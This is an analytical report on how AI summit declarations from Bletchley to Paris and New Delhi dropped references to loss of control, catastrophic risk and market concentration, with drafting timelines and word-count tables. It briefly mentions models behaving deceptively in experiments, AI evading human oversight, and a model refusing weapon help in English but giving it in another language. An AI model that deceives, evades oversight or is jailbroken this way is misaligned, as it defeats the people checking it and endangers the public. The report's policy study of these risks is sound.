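France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The closing statement is the first summit text to mention market concentration. It does not mention loss of control, catastrophic harm or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised at Seoul to work on. China endorsed the statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Negotiators had settled almost all of the wording by 30 January, and the largest known cuts came before then, although the refusals dominated the news.

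### The drafts

The best record of the drafting comes from Brussels, because the European Commission needed the member states' approval to endorse the statement for the EU. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written feedback. It submitted a final version on 4 February.

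*Leaked*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, reproduces in full a draft dated 30 January, probably the one officials discussed the next day. The public knows the earlier drafts mainly through the news service MLex. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described one in December, and *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) later quoted an early draft, possibly the same one. The table adds the 7 February version from the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) and the adopted text from the Élysée's document of the same title (2025).

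| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Early drafts, December 2024 and undated | Starting point: a new global forum on AI governance, and "clear monitoring" of earlier voluntary commitments |
| 14 and 21 January, shown to EU governments | Individual changes unknown |
| 30 January, leaked | Forum and monitoring gone |
| 31 January, shown to EU governments | Probably the leaked draft |
| 4 and 7 February, Council versions | A sentence on "mapping" AI governance replaces one that takes note of work in other forums. By 7 February, a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI |
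| 11 February, adopted | The January sentence returns in place of the one on mapping. "XX countries" becomes "over 100 countries". Two more footnotes |

Apart from the number of countries and the footnotes, the leaked draft and the adopted text match sentence for sentence. They even share the same errors, as where governments will study the job market "though the creation of network of Observatories". According to the Council, the 4 February version reflected the member states' feedback. Either they had given most of that feedback before 30 January, or it amounted to little more than the sentence on mapping, which was gone a week later.

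That sentence referred to a review of AI governance initiatives by one of the summit's working groups. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explain that the review relied on what organisations had declared about themselves. The rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check these declarations, so they decided not to publish the review. The sentence may have been removed because leaders would have been announcing a review that the public couldn't see.

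The Council described its version of 7 February as having only "a minor update in the title". The title has the same words as in the leak, but it now carries the footnote on civil uses, so the minor update may have been the exclusion of military AI. The footnote presents this as the practice of earlier summits, and the Global Digital Compact has the same limit. (The leaked draft may also have had footnotes that Transformer's copy lost.)

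In the Council of the EU's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials asked EU governments on 5 February to vote yes or no on the text by noon the next day. The Council recorded that, after two extensions, every delegation had voted yes by the evening of 6 February. They approved the 4 February version, which probably differed by one sentence from the text that leaders adopted.

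### What went before 30 January

The December draft proposed a forum with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and the network of AI safety institutes. By 30 January, the text no longer included the forum. Governments instead reaffirmed their promise in the Compact to start the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel. The text also no longer mentioned the network of safety institutes, which leaders at Seoul had set out to build. This may be because the forum it was meant to advise had been dropped, rather than because a government objected to safety institutes.

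The early draft also included a sentence on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul: "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved". The adopted text replaced this with "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", so the passage counts as softened. Leaders at Seoul had also used the verb "note" for the companies' commitments. The drafters had tried to go further than Seoul and then returned to agreed language.

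Monitoring would have required only checking which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul and whether these contained thresholds. The results might have pleased the French hosts. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that many of the companies had complied, although none presented its framework at the event. The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* had described the summit as an opportunity to "take stock" of such commitments.

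On 4 February, Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the organisers had scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protections and the environment, as well as on safety.

### Risk and "science fiction"

The table compares the adopted text with the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

| Subject | Earlier summits | Paris | Outcome |
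|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Issues of control" at Bletchley, evading "human oversight" at Seoul | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Scale of harm | "Catastrophic" at Bletchley, "severe" at Seoul | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Risk thresholds | Ministers hoped to have proposals before Paris | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Market concentration | Not mentioned | "Avoiding market concentration" | Added |

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris text, where governments promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) welcomed this reference but found no concrete measures behind it. Safety appears mostly in strings of adjectives such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", and once in a list of subjects for "global reflection". The statement does not mention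 Bengio's report.

The difficulty of getting so many governments to agree may not explain these omissions, because 22 of the 28 countries that had accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley also endorsed the Paris text, including China, India and France. The drafters could have offered the old wording to see whether anyone objected, but nothing in the leaked draft suggests that they did.

France's priorities are a better explanation. The Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2024 that France was giving less priority to misuse and loss of control to promote its own vision of AI governance. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, organised the summit. According to Transformer, she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI,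 describes banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

By "no evidence," Bouverot may have meant only that existing systems could not escape human control, which Bengio and his colleagues accepted. They disagreed if she also meant that there was no reason to expect such a risk from future systems, and Transformer pointed to experiments in which models had behaved deceptively. The first claim alone is a poor reason to leave the subject out of a declaration, since governments usually want to discuss a catastrophe before it becomes possible.

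Bouverot (2025) did use the missing phrase in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, acknowledging that AI raises concerns about "a loss of control" and "concentrations of power". She developed only the second concern, objecting to a revolution "led entirely by a handful of tech giants". By "loss of control" she may have meant countries losing control of their future to foreign companies, rather than machines resisting shutdown.

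### Why "market concentration" stayed

The phrase appears in the third of six priorities that governments "affirmed", which is to make innovation thrive by, among other things, "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". A comma seems to be missing after "concentration". Without it, the text covers only concentration that drives industrial recovery and development, which governments would presumably have the least reason to avoid.

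eTrade for all, a website on digital trade, called the phrase an "explicit and strong" call. It is explicit, but it is hard to see what makes it strong. The statement does not say who should avoid concentration or how, and it defines no level at which a market is too concentrated. A heading, "To deliver on these priorities", introduces three sets of actions, on public-interest AI, energy and jobs. None of them involves competition law.

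The closest measure is a Public Interest AI Platform, which would help people build and share data, open models and other tools. In the press kit, the organisers present it as a response to progress that is "concentrated in a small circle of private actors". The platform could help a university train a model without depending on a large company, but it could not stop a cloud provider from buying a promising rival. Nine governments are listed as founding members, and Italy reserved its decision because it had seen too few details.

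The phrase suited France because the country has AI companies of its own, such as Mistral AI, but none that dominates the world market. The press kit criticises "excessive concentration" and repeatedly invokes "sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign suppliers. France also pursued the issue through competition policy. At a business event during the summit, Benoît Coeuré of the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, argued that once a market has "irreversibly tipped" towards a few firms, it is too late to intervene. In September 2025 French authorities proposed changes to the EU's Digital Markets Act, and in November France and Germany called for fairer cloud and AI markets, according to a document published by the OECD.

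France therefore had binding European law and did not need much from the summit statement. A stronger text could also have been awkward for France, which was courting the companies concerned. The same press kit includes both an objection to concentration and a boast about the research centres that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have in France.

Most of the other governments had no dominant AI company to protect. The United States had several, but the published accounts of its objections do not mention this phrase. Vice President JD Vance shared some of the concern. In his summit speech, quoted by eTrade for all, he warned that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who benefits. He disagreed with the French about the remedy, because he saw regulation as a cause of concentration, while Coeuré wanted regulators to act early to prevent it.

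### The American refusal

Vance spoke on 11 February, on his first foreign trip in office. He told leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, Hersey reported. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He mainly criticized regulation, which he thought could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

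The United States gave no official reason for refusing to endorse the statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The most specific account is a Times report, cited by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, that American officials had asked that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. CSIS adds that they disliked the language on inclusivity and diversity. The statement uses "diversity" twice, to refer to languages and to the "AI ecosystem", though it also mentions gender equality.

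If the Times was right, this is a rare case in which the public knows what a government wanted removed. But the American request probably does not explain why the statement does not mention catastrophe. Existential risk was already absent on 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office, and France had been moving away from the subject since the previous summer. The drafters kept the references to the UN and the environment, which suggests they were not simply following American instructions. The request might still have discouraged attempts to restore the Bletchley wording in the last few days.

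### The British refusal

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Vallance (2025) said the UK government agreed with much of the statement but refused to sign it because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated this explanation in a letter that July. Unlike the UK, the US reportedly objected that the statement covered too much.

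Some observers doubted the official explanation. An analyst at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the UK should "strongly consider" refusing to sign if the United States refused. His comment shows that the idea was being discussed, but not that ministers acted on it.

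The stated reasons fit the text, which never mentions national security. They also fit British policy. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" (quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh), and days after the summit the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Yet the official reasons included "national security" but not loss of control. It is unclear whether the UK asked France to restore the wording it had worked for at Bletchley.

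### China and the other signatories

The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list also has 58 numbered country entries, but it includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. About 100 countries took part in the summit, according to MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025). The Bletchley countries missing from both lists are the United States, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

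The Élysée also lists non-government signatories, among them a European consumer organisation and the AI company Hugging Face. This makes the statement's "we" harder to interpret. The promise to keep addressing risks to information applies equally to China, a French university and a company that hosts AI models, and it would be difficult to hold any one of them to it.

China had endorsed none of the government texts at Seoul, so its endorsement in Paris was a success for France. The statement required little of China and contained some things it could welcome. It supports the UN's work on AI governance, in which China negotiates alongside the G77, and lists the World AI Conference in Shanghai among coming events. Fu Ying, a participant and former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio that the expert report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages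 in Chinese, as Hersey reported. This is weak evidence that China wanted risk left out, since she could have found the report too long without disagreeing with it.

### Critics and defenders

Criticism began when the draft leaked. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that it was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that had helped run a consultation for the summit, called the plan for an observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward" and the Public Interest AI Platform "promising". But he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to groups.

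The RUSI criticism addressed the summit as much as its text. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk rather than "deprioritised" them, and that sessions on companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. Campos and Touzet complained that the organisers had sidelined the scientists behind the expert report.

Defenders of the Paris statement thought it had corrected a mistake. The article on eTrade for all praised a move from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, innovation and the public good. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, argued that fears of extinction had distracted governments from "real and urgent risks". He thought the United States and the UK should have signed, because their support would have helped permanently marginalise the speculative risks.

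There is a reasonable case for this change of priorities, since governments have limited time and people were already losing money to AI-generated scams in 2025, while no AI system had escaped human control. But the statement does little for the priorities that defenders of the change prefer. MacCarthy's list of real risks consists of disinformation, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons made by non-experts, and the Paris text includes only disinformation. The Seoul ministers had named the weapons, so a declaration based on MacCarthy's priorities would have kept more of the Seoul text than the Paris statement did.

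The claim about present harms has a similar weakness. Governments promised a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and the statement includes consumer protection in a long list of subjects to reflect on. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRi, whose concerns are mostly about present harms, told MLex that the summit had "completely ignored" AI's effects on people and the environment. Her criticism is too harsh, since the statement has a paragraph about energy, but it shows that people who worry about extinction were not the only ones disappointed. The defenders' best evidence is the Public Interest AI Platform, which at least had founding members and a purpose.

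The critics disagreed about what should happen next. Campos and Touzet favoured splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals. He expected a single agenda covering extreme risks, social harms and economic growth to produce "watered down outputs" on all of them, and wanted governments to deal with safety and security through a separate process.

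## The New Delhi declaration, 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Its declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it does not address loss of control, catastrophe or market concentration. China endorsed it, as did the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier. Negotiators had settled the wording by 10 February, so they must have made any significant cuts before then.

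### The drafts

Two versions from before the summit are public. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) has the same wording and went to EU governments three days later. The adopted text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), differs from both only in small corrections. It changes "In complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", and drops a placeholder for the number of countries.

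India published the declaration on Saturday 21 February, a day later than planned. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters "we are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The drafts support his explanation, since the delay added names and changed nothing else.

The Council labelled the 10 February draft "revised" on its cover page, so at least one earlier version existed, but none appears to be public. EU governments received notice on 15 January that the European Commission intended to join the discussions, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The EU's part in the drafting therefore took less than four weeks.

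The best account of what disappeared in that period is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group. The firm reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations, and that some provisions appeared to have been softened under "external pressure", but it does not say whose. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) also record the original name in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India. The working group behind the proposal was called "Safe and Trusted AI" in December 2025, according to CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, while the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Both changes count as replacements of "safety" or "safe".

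The commons seems to have changed less than its name. CPPR's *India AI Summit* describes it as a repository of "technical AI safety resources", including evaluation tools and benchmarks, so any government that objected was apparently objecting to the word rather than the tools.

### What a word search finds

The table gives word counts for the adopted text, including headings and related forms such as "catastrophic" and "accessible". The counts are the same in both drafts.

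| Word | Uses |
|---|---|
| Risk, harm, danger, threat | 0 |
| Safe, safety | 0 |
| Control, oversight | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0 |
| Concentration, competition | 0 |
| Frontier | 0 |
| Secure, security | 4 |
| Access | 8 |
| Voluntary | 10 |

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. A word search can miss a warning that uses other words, but the New Delhi declaration takes only a few minutes to read and contains no such warning.

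The closest the declaration comes to a warning is half a sentence on security, which resembles a sentence from Bletchley.

| Element | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "We affirm" | "Noting" | Softened |
| What to understand better | "Potential risks" | "Potential security aspects" | Replaced |
| Importance | "Especially urgent" | "Remains important" | Softened |
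| Response | "Actions to address them" | "Technical solutions" and policies that "enable innovation", among others | Replaced |

Both sentences use the phrase "deepening our understanding", so the drafters may have started from the Bletchley sentence and replaced the alarming parts. But the phrase is common in diplomatic writing, so the overlap could be a coincidence.

The change from "risk" to "aspect" matters most, because an aspect can be good or bad, while a risk is by definition something bad that might happen. In computing, "security" also usually means protection against attackers, such as a thief who steals a model or a criminal who tricks it into helping with fraud. Read this way, the sentence covers some kinds of misuse but not a system that escapes human control without an attacker's help.

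The expert evidence gives no reason why understanding these dangers should have become less urgent. The second edition of Bengio's report, published the same month, has a long chapter on loss of control. At the summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). According to DGA Group, people discussed loss of control at length at side events, but leaders largely avoided it in public.

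### Seven themes and their voluntary initiatives

The declaration has a section on each of seven themes, which India called "chakras". Each section describes a benefit of AI or a condition for achieving it, and then mentions at least one initiative.

| Theme | Main initiative | How governments refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note", "voluntary and non-binding" |
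| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "Take note", "voluntary" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | "Recognize", "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Science | Network of research institutions | "Take note", "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Social empowerment | Platform for sharing lessons | "Take note", "voluntary and collaborative" |
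| Human capital | Principles and a playbook on training workers | "Take note", "voluntary" |
| Resilience and energy efficiency | Guiding principles | "Recognize", "voluntary" |

The labels are legally unnecessary, because a non-binding declaration cannot oblige a government to join these initiatives. They are particularly odd on the Trusted AI Commons, since it is hard to see how a library of testing tools could be binding. But they reassured governments that endorsing the declaration did not mean endorsing the initiatives, which most governments did not endorse. Twenty-five countries and organisations support the charter, according to Singh and colleagues, compared with 92 for the declaration. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from initiatives it thought duplicated the UN's work, according to DGA Group.

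Twenty-two countries support a guidance note on AI governance from the same working group as the Trusted AI Commons. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the group, said in the interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026) that he thought almost none of the 22 would have supported a prescriptive version.

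Governments recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and say that removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure would help science, but they do not say what the barriers are. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, writes that the text "sidestepped" the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies. The Paris statement had called for "avoiding market concentration", so "market concentration" counts as a dropped term.

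Officials in New Delhi openly discussed concentration of power, unlike loss of control. Emmanuel Macron said that France and India did not want to depend on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model, according to DGA Group. Vaishnaw had mentioned "concentration of power" in his foreword to Bengio's report that month. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had a different answer to dependence. He defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and offered to supply that technology.

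The declaration's wording on access is compatible with that offer, because a government could improve access to AI by buying American chips and models. It could also do so by adopting open-source AI, which the declaration recommends "where appropriate". Chinese companies lead in open-source AI, according to DGA Group. The United States and China could therefore both endorse the text without conceding anything to each other.

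### India's aims

India, the first developing country to host a summit in the series, wanted to shift attention from the companies building the most capable models to the people who might benefit from using them. Singh and colleagues describe this as a "third way" between the major AI powers, based on the priorities of developing countries. Perrigo reported that posters across Delhi read "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE", and thought the event also served as a trade fair and an advertisement for India's technology industry. Nolan reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

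Ravindran makes the most developed case against emphasizing existential risk. He argues that it is a reasonable topic for countries that do not need AI to provide basic services, but that in poorer countries AI could improve healthcare and education for many people. He thinks starting the conversation with a "0.0001 percent" chance of extinction would have been the wrong way to frame it. He adds that trust is a broader goal than safety, because people also have to see that a system is safe.

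This is a good argument for opening with AI's benefits, but a weaker one for omitting risk. The Bletchley Declaration also opened with AI's opportunities, and it still mentioned the risk of catastrophe. A hospital that relies on AI for basic care also has more to lose when the system fails. Ravindran gives no source for the percentage, and the experts in Bengio's report disagree too widely to support any such figure.

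He also says that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety and related matters. He counts access and cross-border collaboration among these, so the figure is a poor guide to how many sessions covered dangerous models. By the interview in June 2026, he was more worried about frontier AI. He said new models' ability to find and exploit software flaws on their own was "alarming" if governments were complacent, and that the most capable models were concentrated in "two countries".

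### Who endorsed the declaration

Vaishnaw had more than 70 signatories on 20 February and hoped to pass 80. The next day he announced 88 (86 countries and two international organisations), according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. Colombia is the only other addition on the current official list, which has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

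The list includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. It also includes all 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration except Nigeria and Türkiye. Those 26 accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, so none of them can have thought it unacceptable in every declaration. Their endorsement in New Delhi shows only that they did not insist on including it.

The American endorsement was the most surprising, because Kratsios told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI". The published accounts do not describe what the United States asked India to change. The wording it is known to have wanted is in a separate declaration that it signed with India on 20 February, in which the two governments promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Dawn reported. The summit declaration has a milder version of the same idea, policy frameworks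 that "enable innovation".

The declaration also avoids everything the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris. It does not mention existential risk, the United Nations, inclusivity or diversity, and it refers to AI's demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" without using the word "environment". The Americans may have asked for this, or India may have anticipated their objections. India's own priorities could explain how the declaration handles "safety", but not why it omits "inclusivity", which DGA Group describes as a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. A host is unlikely to leave out its own theme without a reason, so this omission is the best evidence that another government influenced the text.

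Brookings (2026) suggests that the American endorsement may signal support for voluntary cooperation, despite Washington's opposition to formal global governance. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its ministers' complaints a year earlier that the Paris statement lacked clarity on global governance and neglected national security. The New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance, and on national security it contains only a reference to "the importance of security in AI systems".

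### Criticism and the case for breadth

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. She thought its broad support, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The text supports her first complaint, but the second is less certain because Cuba and Iran also signed, presumably for reasons other than pleasing American technology companies. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found the language largely aspirational and traced much of it to past UN resolutions, which would help explain why so few governments objected.

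Singh and colleagues defend the declaration as the most widely endorsed text in the series "by a significant margin". They see it as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. The Paris statement had the support of 58 countries, so the margin is real, though the text may be weaker for having such broad support. India also persuaded the United States and China to endorse the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley. It is less clear that the signatories endorsed what Singh and colleagues call a "common framework", since only about a quarter as many backed the charter.

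### The companies' commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, according to Singh and colleagues. They made two voluntary promises:

- They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
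- They will improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries.

The stated aim was to "advance inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Neither promise names a specific danger. The companies' Seoul commitments did not either, but they required each company to define intolerable risks and to hold back a model if it could not control those risks. IAPS calls the New Delhi text a "retreat" from Seoul.

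Both promises could still be useful for safety. Testing in more languages might reveal, for example, that a model refuses to help design a weapon when asked in English but helps when asked in Swahili. Usage data could show which decisions people were handing over to AI, which is relevant to passive loss of control. But the companies promised the data for economic research, and aggregated figures might not show whether anyone was still checking the system's work.

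Stuart Russell told Nolan that it was "a good sign" there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome left them out. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight" in what they required of companies. Two companies, which he did not name, still declined to sign.

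## Which terms survived across the texts

Governments adopted eight main texts in this series between October 2023 and February 2026. None contains the phrase "loss of control". Only the Bletchley Declaration contains "catastrophic", and only the Global Digital Compact and the Paris statement mention concentrated market power. The warnings were most detailed in the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024, which followed Bletchley, but they had almost disappeared from the summit texts nine months later.

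### Scoring the texts

The table scores each text on each of the three terms, using this scale:

- **0, absent:** the text does not raise the subject.
- **1, alluded to:** the wording could include the danger but also fits milder things.
- **2, named:** the text uses the term or a close equivalent.
- **3, named with a mechanism:** the text also describes how the danger might come about.
- **4, tied to a commitment:** the text also has someone promise to do something about it, however weakly.

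| Adopted text | Loss of control | Catastrophic or severe risk | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 principles, 2023 | 1: "unintended capabilities" | 1: "substantial risks" | 0 |
| G7 code, 2023 | 1: "self-replicating" models | 4: a "chain reaction" affecting "an entire city" | 0 |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1: "issues of control" | 2: "catastrophic" harm | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
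| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 3: "evade human oversight" | 4: "severe risks" | 0 |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | 1: "human oversight" | 1: "new risks for humanity" | 2: "market power" |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2: "market concentration" |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several of these scores are debatable. The G7 code gets a 4 because companies "commit to devote attention" to the risk of a chain reaction, but it would get a 1 if only the words "catastrophic" and "severe" counted. Someone who reads "issues of control" as a diplomatic way of saying loss of control would give Bletchley a 2. Promises of wider access to AI score 0 for market concentration because wider access may not reduce concentration.

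The companies' Seoul commitments have no row because governments did not adopt them. Based on the copy published by AGORA, the commitments would score 4 on severe risk, since the signatories promise to withhold a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The UN resolution that set up the scientific panel also has no row because it is mostly about procedure.

No text that uses the word "catastrophic" scores above 2 in that column. The two texts that score 4 use milder or narrower wording, so governments have used their strongest word only where no promise depended on it.

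### Counting "risk", "safety" and "control"

The counts cover the body of each text and its section headings, but not its title, footnotes or separate list of endorsers. A hyphenated compound counts as one word. "Risk" includes "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based", and "control" includes "controls". "Safety" does not include "safe".

The comparison covers the G7 principles and code, the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul government texts as reprinted in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Élysée's Paris statement, and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. It excludes the Compact because most of that text concerns internet access, data and online rights, so a low rate there would reflect its subject more than its view of AI.

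Here is the full count for Bletchley:

| Passage | Words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and uses of AI | 211 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks in daily life | 106 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier AI | 181 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| International cooperation | 184 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Roles of different actors | 89 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Responsibilities of developers | 99 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agenda for frontier risk | 129 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
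| Research and next meeting | 136 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,135** | **18** | **12** | **2** |

The rate for "risk" is therefore 18 ÷ 1,135 × 1,000, or 15.9 per thousand words. The same method gives these rates for the other texts:

| Adopted text | Words | "Risk" per 1,000 | "Safety" per 1,000 | "Control" per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 principles | 1,271 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| G7 code | 2,425 | 20.2 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
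| Bletchley Declaration | 1,135 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Seoul Declaration, without annex | 682 | 5.9 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 1,771 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 0 |
| Paris statement | 793 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration | 916 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word totals vary slightly with the counting method. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) gives the Paris statement 799 words, but using that total would not change the statement's rates at one decimal place. The Paris rate for "risk" is based on a single use, so a second use would double it.

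Singh and colleagues' count of references to "AI safety" seems to combine "safe" and "safety". The two words together appear 15 times in Bletchley and six times in Paris, matching their count, but only 12 times in the Seoul Declaration, where they count 14. Seoul uses these words more often for its length than Bletchley does, even though its total is slightly lower, because it is about 40% shorter.

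### What the counts miss

The results for "control" are the most misleading. The Seoul ministers never used the word, but they wrote the most detailed description of AI escaping supervision in any of these texts. Ranking the texts by this word would put theirs level with New Delhi's. The G7 code uses the word three times, twice for security measures and once for a system's ability to control physical equipment.

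Word counts also include negated uses of "risk", such as the code's call for testing so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". Even a declaration that AI posed no risk at all would add one to the count. Set phrases inflate the totals too, since ten of the code's 49 uses of "risk" are in "risk-based" or "risk management", which describe a way of working rather than a danger.

Some uses of "safety" are only part of a name. One of the four uses in the Paris statement is in the title of the Bletchley summit, and three of the eight in the Seoul Declaration are in the titles of a summit or document. The Seoul annex on safety institutes uses "safety" 14 times without naming a danger. The counts also include "safety" and "risks" where the Seoul ministers, in their statement, praise AI's potential for "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents", although AI is the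 remedy there.

### Broad adjectives and named dangers

Broad adjectives such as "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" seem to outlast named dangers, and the tables mostly support this. "Trustworthy" appears in all seven of the G7 and summit texts, including the New Delhi text, which drops every named danger. In the Compact, the United Nations also promises a "safe and secure digital future" but only alludes to loss of control and catastrophe.

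"Safe" did not last, however. *AI Safety* (2024) points out that it was the first adjective in a declaration that 29 nations issued in New Delhi in December 2023, at a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI. When governments returned to the city in 2026, they asked for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI instead. Brookings cites that phrase as evidence that safety still played a part in the discussions. This reading has some merit, since a robust system keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it, but that is only reassuring if the system was already doing what people wanted.

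Bletchley is an exception, because its negotiators removed "dangerous", which is as broad as "safe", and kept "catastrophic". A narrower and more accurate claim is that adjectives tend to survive when they describe the AI governments want rather than the AI they fear.

### AI systems as agents

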